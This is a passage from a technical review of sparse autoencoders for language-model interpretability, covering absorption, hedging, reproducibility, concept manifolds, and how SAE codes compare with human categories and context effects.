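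But splitting can also add entries without adding information. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every object using two at a time, while nine latents, one for each combination, can describe the same objects using one at a time.

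Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one, and a blue square is their sum. Separate latents reconstruct it with strengths of 1 and 1, which add up to 2. A single "blue square" latent, pointing halfway between the two directions, reconstructs it with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so the single latent has the lower loss because its total strength is lower. A dictionary with room for nine latents will tend to learn the combinations, even if the model has only six features.

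### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. It happens when one feature always comes with another, as the word "short" always comes with "starts with S". If "short" has direction t, "starts with S" has direction s, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors, then the activation is s for most words that start with S and s + t for "short". A dictionary with one entry for each feature represents "short" with both entries at strength 1.

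Now add a share δ of s to the entry for "short", so that its direction becomes t + δs. At the same time, change the encoder row for "starts with S" from s to s − δt. Other words starting with S get the same code as before. For "short", the strengths are now 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)s + (t + δs) = s + t

The reconstruction is exact for any δ between 0 and 1, but the strengths add up to only 2 − δ. The penalty is lowest when δ is 1, where the "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short". This proof by Chanin and colleagues allows the entry for "short" to grow longer than 1, which people training these dictionaries usually prevent. If its length stays at 1, full absorption lowers the sum from 2 to 1.41 instead of 1, so absorption still reduces the penalty.

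They also found absorption in a real dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One latent was active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent's direction was about a fifth as close to the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, the "short" latent no longer had much effect on the model's answer about the first letter. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

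The features don't always have to occur together. In a toy model where the narrower feature came with the broader one 95% of the time, the latent for the broader feature had a strength of 1.00 when that feature occurred alone and 0.67 when both occurred.

A latent can therefore weaken or switch off in a new context even though the model's feature is still present. Suppose a latent for photo albums absorbed "irreplaceable". A readout that used the "irreplaceable" latent to pick what to save from a fire would then miss the album. It would need an extra weight for albums, which it couldn't learn from other objects. In the toy models, a correct dictionary exists but the SAE doesn't find it, so absorption alone isn't evidence against fixed dictionaries.

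### Hedging

A dictionary that is too small has a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traces to the reconstruction error. Suppose 10% of tokens are about dogs and 30% are about other animals. The model represents a dog as "animal" plus "dog", but the dictionary has room for only one latent, which uses the same direction for encoding and decoding.

If the latent points exactly along "animal", it reconstructs the other animals perfectly but misses the "dog" part of every dog, giving an average squared error of 0.1. If it tilts 17 degrees towards "dog", the error on dogs falls by more than the error on other animals rises, and the average drops to 0.07. The latent with the lowest error therefore includes a small "dog" component, which it adds even when the animal is a cat. When two features tend to exclude each other, the latent for one subtracts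 a little of the other.

To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old latent had mixed in part of a feature that now had its own latent, it should lose that part. They measured how far the old latents moved along the new latents' directions, compared with random directions. The movement was much smaller in larger dictionaries but above zero at every size from 128 to 65,536 latents.

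Random directions may be too weak a baseline. Latents probably drift during training along directions in which activations vary a lot, and new latents tend to point along those directions too. The small movements in the largest dictionaries may therefore not be hedging. Still, larger dictionaries have less hedging but more absorption.

### Is there a definitive list?

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find what they call canonical units, which would form a unique and complete list and could not be divided further.

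Researchers tested completeness by comparing two SAEs for GPT-2, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. The larger one had 657 latents with no close match in the smaller one, including a latent for the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstructions, so the smaller SAE had missed some information entirely.

To test whether latents can be divided, one study trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary, treating each direction as an activation. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and used about four for each direction. It represented the latent for Albert Einstein with entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of the entries used for a latent, GPT-4o-mini picked that latent's label from five options 73% of the time.

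The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so its entries leave out much of each latent. Absorption could also explain why the latents divide. In the earlier example, the direction t + δs divides into "short" and "starts with S", although "short" is a feature of its own. Likewise, the Einstein latent may have absorbed "scientist" and "starts with E" while the model also has a feature for Einstein. So Leask and colleagues have shown that latents can be divided, but not that the model's features can. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

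### Training the same dictionary again

Repeated training runs produce dictionaries that only partly overlap, so either there is no single best dictionary or training doesn't reliably find it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) counted a latent as shared between two runs if its encoder row and its direction both closely matched those of the same latent in the other run. By this standard, 42% of latents were shared for Pythia-160M, compared with the 30% already mentioned for the much larger Llama-3-8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each run had no match in any other run. Larger dictionaries overlapped less than smaller ones.

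In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably because the dictionaries were smaller and a match required only similar directions.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Latents found in at least 95% of other runs | Latents found in at most 5% |
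|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on strengths | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK trained for several values of k | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the types that reconstructed activations better were less repeatable. Longer training made TopK more repeatable only up to a point, and after 10 billion tokens about 8% of its latents still almost never recurred. These latents mostly activated on rare surface patterns such as word fragments. Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

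Gerasimov and colleagues used a toy model to show how latents can differ between runs even when the underlying structure is the same. It had 80 features with separate directions and 20 that lay in one plane. The SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but the latents for the other 20 recurred only about 25% of the time. Many different sets of directions can cover a plane, and each run found a different one. The plane was the same every time, so the structure has a fixed description even though no single list of directions is reliable.

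They argue that something similar happens in GPT-2, because the unstable latents from one run span much the same space as those from another. But that space takes up about 60% of the available dimensions. Two random spaces of that size would also overlap a lot, so the overlap is much weaker evidence than a recurring plane.

### Nested and anchored dictionaries

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025. Like a set of Russian dolls, it contains smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Leaving out the sparsity penalty, its loss is

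Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. One version for Gemma-2-2B used the first 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 latents, and then all 32,768. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 128 latents and "short" is not. If "starts with S" were inactive on "short", the first 128 latents would reconstruct that word badly, and the loss would rise. This removes much of the incentive for absorption.

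However, the first 128 latents form a very small dictionary, so they hedge more. In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues therefore gave each level its own weight in the loss. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level made absorption and hedging nearly cancel out. For Gemma-2-2B, weighting each level 0.75 times as much as the next larger one improved several benchmark scores over both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs. But a single weight can't always balance every group of features, and both absorption and hedging remained.

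Thomas Fel and colleagues developed archetypal SAEs for vision models to make dictionaries more repeatable. These SAEs tie each direction to weighted averages of real data points, which limits how much training runs can diverge. Gerasimov and colleagues instead built a dictionary from the latents that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary.

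Repeatability alone doesn't make a dictionary correct. A rule that always chose the same two directions to describe a plane would give the same dictionary every time, whether or not the model used those directions.

### The shapes that SAEs assume

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that an SAE's design limits which concepts its latents can match. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when a weighted sum of the activation's numbers exceeds a threshold, so it covers everything on one side of a flat boundary.

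Suppose a model represents cold, mild and hot as lengths 1, 2 and 3 along the same direction. A latent with a threshold of 2.5 responds only to hot, and one with a threshold of 1.5 responds to mild and hot. No threshold makes a latent respond only to mild.

A TopK latent is active only if its score is among the k highest. If we ignore the offsets, doubling an activation doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so cold, mild and hot activate the same latents if they differ only in magnitude. TopK can separate concepts only if they point in different directions. It also activates a fixed number of latents, which is a poor fit when some concepts need one direction and others need two or more.

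Hindupur and colleagues report that SAEs missed concepts that didn't fit their assumptions, both in artificial data and in real activations. They designed an SAE called SpaDE to allow for curved boundaries and concepts of different dimensions, and it found some concepts the other SAEs had missed. They conclude that no single design is best for all data.

A missed concept may still be present in the code as a combination of latents. In the temperature example, "mild" means that the lower-threshold latent is active and the higher-threshold one is not. A readout could use that combination, but nobody would find "mild" by reading a list of the latents' labels.

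SAEs also have trouble with concepts that overlap and occur together. As in the earlier example with three latents, an encoder that uses the same directions as the dictionary gets the strengths wrong when those directions overlap. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, show that training such an SAE pushes latents that are active together towards perpendicular directions, while other latents can still overlap. Most SAEs have a separate encoder, which relaxes this constraint.

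Another solution is to choose latents one at a time. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) used an encoder that picks the best-matching latent, subtracts its contribution and repeats this on what is left. On images of handwritten digits, this SAE learned directions that overlapped more than those of standard SAEs, and it reconstructed the images better with the same number of active latents. So some of the apparent structure of a dictionary comes from the way standard encoders choose all their latents at once.

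### Curved concepts

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied curved shapes they call manifolds, such as the circle of weekdays. They also found manifolds for years, ages, temperatures and colours. These shapes affect what the model does, since gradually moving an activation from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average changed the model's predictions smoothly.

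A dictionary could describe such a shape in three ways. Suppose the days lie on a circle of radius 1 centred on (2, 2).

- In global capture, a small group of latents describes the whole shape. Two latents, one for each coordinate, would both be active for every day, and their strengths would give the day's position on the circle.
- In tiling, each latent covers one part of the shape. There might be seven latents, one for each day.
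- In dilution, many latents overlap without forming a compact group. One might respond to the weekend, another to Friday and Saturday, and several more to Saturday alone.

The sparsity penalty favours tiling, where different latents cover different parts of a shape. If two latents capture the whole circle, a day at (3, 2) needs strengths of 3 and 2, a total of 5, but a latent pointing straight at that day needs a strength of only about 3.6. Tiling is also necessary if the SAE allows too few active latents to capture the whole shape at once.

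Bhalla and colleagues first trained TopK SAEs on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. Small groups of latents captured the shapes best when about four latents were active at a time. The researchers then trained five types of SAE, including Matryoshka, on Llama-3.1-8B, with 64, 128 or 256 active latents. For each shape, they added latents to a group one at a time and measured how much of the shape the group could reconstruct. On average, reconstruction kept improving until the group had far more latents than the shape had dimensions, which they classify as dilution.

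Among the latents for calendar years, many responded to the last digit and so were active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Bhalla and colleagues count this as fragmentation. But it could be an efficient description, because ten latents for digits and ten for decades can identify any year in a century. "Ends in 7" might well be a feature that the model uses. An SAE that fails to capture a smooth curve may still capture how the model represents years.

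The researchers could often reassemble the shapes by looking at which latents were active together and which excluded each other. This method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and revealed a new group for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Comparing the latents' directions worked less well. The researchers warn that the grouping is unreliable because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

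These results are evidence against describing concepts with a list of single directions, but a circle can be just as fixed as a direction. Each shape came from sentences that followed a template and differed mainly in the day, year or temperature, so the experiment doesn't show whether the circle for days stays in place when the context changes.

### One label for many latents

Labels can hide how widely a concept is spread. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 latents from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M that experts had labelled by hand. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 latents. On average, knowing a label narrowed the choice of latent only to the equivalent of about seven equally likely candidates.

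These figures overstate the repetition within a single dictionary because they combine two models and many layers. Information about plural nouns at one layer may well carry over to the next, where another dictionary has its own latent for it. The labels also averaged only three words, which makes repetition more likely. But some of the repetition was within a single layer and component, including ten latents labelled "she" and nine labelled "he".

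The usual way to score a label is to check whether it predicts when its latent is active. McCann points out that this doesn't test whether the label distinguishes the latent from similar ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs for an untrained, randomly initialised GPT-2 could also get high scores.

According to the experts' notes, one of the latents labelled "plural nouns" was active in algebra, another in scientific text, and another in several languages. Someone who read only the labels might conclude that the same latent was active in all these contexts, while someone who tracked a single latent might conclude that the concept had disappeared when the text turned to algebra. To find out whether the model's concept has changed, researchers need to follow the whole group of latents or test the activations directly.

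## Testing dictionary codes against human categories

A dictionary can spread "bird" over many latents and still represent birds similarly, as long as robins and sparrows activate mostly the same ones. Researchers can test this by checking whether things that people put in the same category have similar codes. But they need to test the model's activations first, because a dictionary can only recover categories that are present there.

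### Categories in the activations

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested word vectors from more than 40 models against three sets of typicality ratings from the 1970s, two by Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. The ratings cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, and the vectors were for the same words. Some were static embeddings, which a model looks up before its first layer. Others came from later layers, as the model read a neutral sentence such as "This is a robin."

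They sorted the vectors with k-means, which forms a chosen number of groups so that each vector is close to its group's average. They compared these groups with the human categories using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 1 if two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than by chance. At each model's best layer, AMI was typically about 0.55, so the models recovered much of the human grouping. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

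Typicality was much harder to find. Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each item's vector and the vector for its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated these similarities with people's typicality ratings. For the static embeddings of Llama 3.1 70B, the correlations were between 0.12 and 0.16 on the three datasets. Word2vec, a far simpler model, reached 0.35 to 0.44. The layers that best separated categories usually matched the typicality ratings less well than the static embeddings did.

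Noise in the ratings can't explain such low figures. In Scott's data, two students' rankings correlated at 0.51 on average. By the standard formula, one student's ranking should then correlate with the average of a very large group at about √0.51, or 0.71.

The way the correlations were calculated may explain part of the shortfall. The reported significance levels are consistent with pooling all the items in a dataset, rather than calculating a separate correlation within each category. If "fruit" is closer to all its members than "furniture" is to its own, a model could rank the members of each category perfectly and still get a low overall correlation.

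Other ways of reading the models give better results. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) found strong typicality effects in the probabilities that language models assign, mainly for categories that were common in the training text. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) used newer data from Italian speakers. It compared the probabilities that models assigned to two sentences of the form "X is a type of Y", where people named one X much more readily than the other. Models were better at picking the readily named example when the difference between the two was large.

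With Xu and colleagues' description prompts, similarities between activations correlated at 0.78 with people's similarity ratings for pairs of words, compared with 0.46 for a set of static word vectors. The ratings measure similarity rather than typicality, but the result suggests that activations can contain more of what people know than they do when the model reads "This is a robin."

Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do but lose nuance. Their efficiency score gets worse as items get farther from the average of their group. K-means is designed to make these distances small, so its groups had a built-in advantage over the human categories, whatever the models had learned.

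### Comparing sets of latents

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated these tests with SAE codes. They reduced each code to its signature, the set of latents that are active, ignoring how strongly. If a word had several tokens, they combined the signatures of all of them. They measured the similarity of two signatures A and B by their Jaccard overlap:

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

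The overlap between two sets of latents is the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If "robin" and "sparrow" each activate 60 latents and share 20 of them, the overlap is 20/100, or 0.2.

Signature overlap partly reflects meaning. When Bolik and colleagues used a related measure to find the nearest neighbours of text snippets, one group consisted mostly of passages about political conferences. They then grouped the items from the typicality studies by overlap and compared these groups with the human categories. The table shows AMI at the best layer, with the lowest and highest scores for models that had several SAEs.

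| Model | Activations | SAE signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.38–0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.49 | 0.39–0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.37–0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.36–0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.27–0.44 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Signatures did clearly worse than activations for GPT-2 and Llama. For the three largest Gemma models, the best SAE did slightly better than activations, but it was the best of six. For every Gemma model and dictionary size, the SAE that allowed the most active latents did better than the one that allowed the fewest. Codes short enough to read easily may therefore be worse at showing which things belong together.

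Static embeddings scored only 0.06 to 0.12. Shani and colleagues report an average of 0.45 for such embeddings, but most values in their detailed results are below 0.15. The lower figures suggest that much of the grouping develops in later layers.

Bolik and colleagues calculated a separate typicality correlation for each category, and the results were scattered around zero. With about 31 items in an average category, chance would produce correlations of around 0.18 in either direction, so the scatter means little. But if signatures captured typicality well, most of the correlations would be clearly positive.

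Similarities between signatures followed similarities between activations at the same layer, though not perfectly. Activations read this way also failed to match typicality, so the signatures' failure doesn't show that the dictionary lost anything.

Signatures also discard how strongly each latent is active. The codes (5, 0.1) and (0.1, 5) have identical signatures, so their overlap is 1, but their cosine similarity is only 0.04. A latent that is strong for robins and weak for penguins could be a good guide to typicality, but the signatures would only show that it is active for both birds.

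### From "shovel" to "yellow shovel"

If a code is simply a list of the input's properties, "yellow shovel" should keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". Bolik and colleagues tested this with 200 sequences, each starting with a noun and adding up to five adjectives, in sentences such as "This is a yellow shovel." They looked only at the latents active on the noun itself. If S₀ is the noun's signature without adjectives and Sₖ is its signature after k adjectives, the share of lost latents is

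|S₀ \ Sₖ| / |S₀|

where S₀ \ Sₖ contains the latents in S₀ that are missing from Sₖ. If "shovel" activates 50 latents and 20 of them are inactive in "yellow shovel", the share is 40%.

Adjectives typically switched off 20–60% of the noun's latents. The share was higher in later layers, where a single adjective switched off about half. It also grew with more adjectives, but the first one usually had the largest effect.

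Bolik and colleagues describe this as a mismatch with human judgements of how much a concept has changed, but they didn't collect any such judgements. They assumed that a yellow shovel is no less a shovel. That is true of category membership, but an adjective can change other expectations, as "wooden" does for spoons. A yellow shovel might be a plastic toy, in which case a latent for heavy tools should weaken.

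Some of the lost latents may have had little to do with shovels. The first adjective also changes the word before the noun, and models carry information about the previous word into the current activation. A latent for "comes straight after 'a'" should therefore switch off. The experiment has no neutral baseline, such as "This is the shovel", to show how many latents are lost when the description of the object stays the same.

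To check that SAEs can keep old latents while adding new ones, Bolik and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations built from up to 100 known features in 50 dimensions. Each feature was active 20% of the time, independently of the others. The team gave the SAE one feature, then another, then both together. For most dictionary sizes, the signature for both was close to the two separate signatures combined, with overlaps of about 0.8 to 1. Larger simulations gave similar results once the dictionary was wide enough, as did simulations with directions taken from a real SAE.

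So an SAE doesn't have to lose latents when features combine. However, the artificial activation for two features was always the sum of their separate activations. A language model's activation for "yellow shovel" may not be the sum of its activations for "yellow" and "shovel", and its features are not independent. The comparison therefore can't show whether the SAE or the model causes the losses. A TopK SAE, such as those for GPT-2, is an exception because it must drop an old latent for every new one once it reaches its limit on active latents.

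Many of the lost latents had been active earlier in the model. Bolik and colleagues took the SAE from the layer where a latent was lost and applied it to earlier layers for the same phrase. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model, about 60% of lost latents had been active in an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. The model may have used the information and then stopped representing it, which an SAE applied to only one layer would miss. But checking many layers also gives each latent more chances to be active, and an SAE trained on one layer may be unreliable on another.

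Bolik and colleagues also looked at the lost latents' readings before the function f sets small values to zero. A strongly negative reading would suggest that something in the phrase opposes the latent. In the same Gemma model, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier had readings near zero on the noun. They conclude that the model removed these latents rather than suppressed them.

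However, "near zero" covers both large and small drops. Suppose a latent needs a reading above 1 to be active. Its reading might fall from 10 to 0.9 or only from 1.2 to 0.9, and either way it counts as lost and near zero. If most losses are of the smaller kind, the signatures greatly exaggerate how much an adjective changes the code.

Mistral differed in that its readings were mostly negative. This may partly reflect the cut-off for "near zero". Its SAE uses a ReLU, so an inactive latent's reading is never above zero, and it counted as near zero only if it was between −0.1 and 0. The Gemma SAEs have a positive threshold, so their inactive latents can have readings on either side of zero.

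Bolik and colleagues considered two explanations for the losses:

- Interference: because dictionary directions overlap, adding "yellow" could lower the reading of a "shovel" latent by accident. To simulate this, they added up to 2,000 random dictionary directions to a noun's activation, scaled so that the total change was as long as the activation itself. In some layers this switched off as many latents as real adjectives did. But in the Gemma models it happened mainly in early and middle layers, while the real losses increased with depth.
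- Absorption: if this were the main cause, the Gemma SAEs should lose fewer latents, because they are Matryoshka SAEs. They lost latents at much the same rate as the others.

They conclude that neither explanation is sufficient. The evidence against interference is fairly good, although a mixture of random directions is a poor imitation of an adjective. The evidence against absorption is weaker because no model in the study had both Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs, so differences between the models could have hidden a benefit from the Matryoshka SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs also still have some absorption.

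Because of these losses, an inactive latent is not reliable evidence that a property is absent, though the losses don't count against a fixed list of directions. A group of latents found for "shovel" in simple sentences may not be active in a longer description.

### Concepts as sets of inputs

Signatures start from an input and list its latents. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, start from a latent and list the inputs that activate it. They treat a human concept as a set of inputs too, so that matching a latent to a concept means comparing two sets. Several latents can also work together, by selecting only the inputs that activate all of them. Zhang and colleagues define three levels of success:

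- Detection: the latents are all active on every member of the concept, but perhaps on other inputs too.
- Separation: the latents are all active on every member, and at least one is inactive on every other input in the data.
- Approximation: the region of activation space where all the latents are active closely fits the concept, even in places where there are no data.

If all irreplaceable things are valuable, a latent that is active on everything valuable would detect them, but it would also be active on expensive televisions. A second latent for personal belongings might exclude the televisions. Even if the latents separate the concept perfectly in the data, they may only approximate it, because they may also be active on untested things outside the concept.

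Zhang and colleagues prove which concepts the latents of a ReLU SAE can separate if the encoder can take any values. A single latent can separate a concept only if one flat boundary can divide all its members from everything else. Several latents can do it if no non-member lies within the concept's convex hull, the smallest region that contains all the members and every straight line between them.

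In the earlier temperature example, where cold, mild and hot have lengths 1, 2 and 3, two latents can separate "mild" if one is active above 1.5 and the other below 2.5. No number of latents can separate "extreme temperature", meaning cold or hot, because mild lies between the two and any latent active on both is also active on mild. Things to take from a burning house may be a similar case, since they have so little in common that many things worth leaving behind could lie between them.

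This limit applies only when every latent has to be active. A weighted readout can instead add the latents' strengths. If one latent is active below 1.5 and another above 2.5, the sum is positive for cold and hot but zero for mild. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a readout for goal-based categories.

Combining latents often helped. Zhang and colleagues scored the match between sets with F1, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls when members are missed or other inputs are wrongly included. For images of a fish called a tench, one ReLU latent scored 0.45 and five together scored 0.77. For sentences from one-star reviews, using three latents instead of one raised the score only from 0.54 to 0.59. Testing for one latent per concept can therefore underestimate what a dictionary contains.

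Their test on a language model used 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and a simple concept, the first letter of a token. For each letter, they considered the latents that were active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter, and chose the one active on the fewest tokens overall. Only 5% of the chosen latents closely matched their letter, and most were too broad. The latent for "b", for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to represent something like "b near the start". The 70% requirement favours broad latents, so the share of close matches would probably be higher for combinations of latents.

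A rule describing the "b" latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens from the task but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. So a label can look accurate because the test contains few of the inputs where it fails.

The latents also rarely reproduced the nesting of human categories. Every token that starts with "wa" also starts with "w", just as every robin is a bird. Of 58,104 such pairs, only 0.8% had a latent for the narrower concept whose inputs were a smaller set within those of the broader concept's latent. In 39% of pairs, the same latent served for both concepts. Letter categories are very different from categories like birds and furniture, but the result shows that a dictionary can capture something close to a human concept without sharing its boundaries.

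### Tests that change the goal

All the tests with typicality ratings used goal-free judgements and neutral sentences. Shani and colleagues tried eight versions of the prompt, such as "The concept of robin is", but none gave the model a purpose. A single average rating leaves out the effects of context, such as coffee becoming a more typical beverage during a break, so a dictionary that matched the ratings perfectly might still fail when the context changed. The age of the ratings is probably a smaller problem, since Scott's replication produced similar averages.

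Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, varied the goal by telling a model to focus on either shape or colour before each picture. They studied two models that process both text and images, using pictures of simple objects in six shapes and six colours. To measure the effect, they computed a direction for each attribute by subtracting the average activation for all objects from the average for objects with that attribute. They did this without any text, so the directions didn't depend on the goal.

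Telling the models to focus on shape mainly increased each object's projection onto its shape direction, and telling them to focus on colour mainly increased the projection onto its colour direction. This is how reweighting would look inside a model, with the same directions but different strengths. When Song and colleagues removed the effect, the models became less confident in their answers.

They also found a direction for "relevant to the current question". If the question was how many shapes were green, adding this direction to a blue cross could make the model count it too. Adding the direction worked about 60% of the time for counting and nearly always for yes/no questions and questions about position. A direction found with one task usually worked for another, so it is relative in the same way as OthelloGPT's direction for "my disc".

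These results support fixed directions, but they don't test a dictionary. Song and colleagues chose the shapes and colours in advance and calculated a direction for each, whereas an SAE would have to find the directions without labels. Shape and colour are also visible in every picture, but "irreplaceable" isn't a visible property and may need to be worked out for a particular goal.

The behavioural results in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) are less encouraging. Language models choosing between products for pleasure or practical use didn't reweight the products' properties as people do. Examples in the prompt did shift their choices, so the models were sensitive to context in some way. The study didn't examine activations, and a model could represent the relevant properties without using them as people would.

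None of these studies fits a goal-dependent readout to SAE codes and checks it against people's judgements. *LECAT* (2026) describes language models' flexible use of categories more generally as underexplored. The adjective experiment suggests one difficulty. If adding "yellow" can switch off half of the latents for "shovel", adding "to anchor a boat" could change the code at least as much. Weights fitted to codes from neutral sentences might then fail on codes from sentences that mention the goal, even if both sets of codes contain the right information.

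## Dictionaries and encoders that take context into account

When an ordinary SAE processes "shovel" in "This is a yellow shovel", it uses only the activation for "shovel". The language model has already put some information about "yellow" into that activation, but the SAE can't use its own codes for the earlier words. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue that this suits language poorly, because what a text has already said usually stays relevant. Their alternative keeps a fixed list of directions but lets earlier tokens affect the code.

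### Why the loss assumes independence

For a text of T tokens, the SAE's loss adds up to

L = Σ_t (‖x_t − x̂_t‖² + λ‖z_t‖₁)

We can read this loss as the negative logarithm of a probability, so that minimising it means finding the most probable codes. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the two terms correspond to two probabilities multiplied together. The first is the probability of the activations given the codes. The second is the prior, which is how probable the codes were before anyone saw the activations:

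P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λ Σ_t ‖z_t‖₁) = Π_t exp(−λ‖z_t‖₁)

The prior is a product of one factor per token, so it treats the codes of different tokens as independent. All the factors have the same form, so the expected sparsity is also the same at token 500 as at token 5. The same is true of a TopK SAE, which applies the same limit to each token separately. The argument holds only approximately for BatchTopK, because a token that uses more latents leaves fewer for the rest of the batch.

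Suppose two neighbouring tokens have either the codes (2, 0) and (2, 0) or the codes (2, 0) and (0, 2). The penalty is 4λ in both cases, so this prior makes the two pairs equally likely. A prior under which topics tend to last would make the first pair more likely.

However, an independent prior doesn't make the codes independent. If neighbouring activations are similar, an ordinary encoder will often give them similar codes. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) measured how long the projection onto a latent's direction stays raised after the latent is active, using ordinary SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. For example, if the projection averages 1, rises to 5 when the latent is active and is 3 ten tokens later, half of the increase remains. The increase lasted longer in real documents than in texts made by joining sentences from different documents,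 so some of the persistence came from the wider document.

Luo and colleagues also tried adding a token's earlier codes to its reconstruction, with one weight per latent. This reduced the error on new text, but only when the earlier codes came from the same document. The ordinary SAE had therefore missed some information that lay along its own directions.

### How much of an activation comes from its context

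Lubana and colleagues tested the independence assumption on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first estimated how many dimensions the activations use at each position in a text. They took activations from the same position in many texts, scaled them to length one and compared every pair:

d = 1 / (average squared cosine similarity)

If the activations divide evenly among k perpendicular directions, two chosen at random share a direction with probability 1/k, so the average is 1/k and d equals k. In both models, d rose steadily along the text but stayed nearly constant when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text. They conclude that later activations contain more concepts and need more latents.

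That doesn't follow, because d measures the variety between texts rather than the contents of one activation. In the example with k directions, each activation needs only one latent, however large k is. Many texts begin similarly and then diverge, which would raise d even if every activation contained the same number of features. A more direct test would be to count how many latents an SAE needs at each position to reach a given error.

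The measurement isn't evidence against a fixed list of directions either, because Lubana and colleagues justify d by assuming that all activations come from one unchanging dictionary and that only the use of its entries changes along the text.

They also measured how much each activation overlaps with its context by projecting it onto the space spanned by the activations before it. With a context of 500 tokens, the projection explained up to 80% of the variance.

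Some of this overlap would occur by chance. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 500 random directions would explain about 22% of the variance of random vectors. Activations from an unrelated text would probably explain more, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. The projection also uses the current activation to find the best combination of earlier ones, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how well earlier activations predict the current one. Still, the similarity between an activation and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier changed with position, which is hard to reconcile with a prior in which activations have the same distribution at every position and are unrelated across positions.

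### Why a tight limit makes latents switch

Lubana and colleagues also prove that limiting the number of active latents can force an SAE to split a smooth set of activations among different sets of latents. Suppose the activations near some point can vary in m independent ways, and the SAE can use only K latents for each activation, with K smaller than m. If the same K latents were active at every nearby point, the reconstructions would lie in a flat space of K dimensions. Activations that vary in m independent ways don't fit into that space, so the SAE would reconstruct some of them with a large error. An SAE with low error must therefore use different sets of latents for different points in the neighbourhood.

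The earlier example with three latents shows this for K = 1. The direction (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds (3, 4) exactly, but by itself it can only produce points on one line. The SAE has to switch to other latents to rebuild points off that line accurately.

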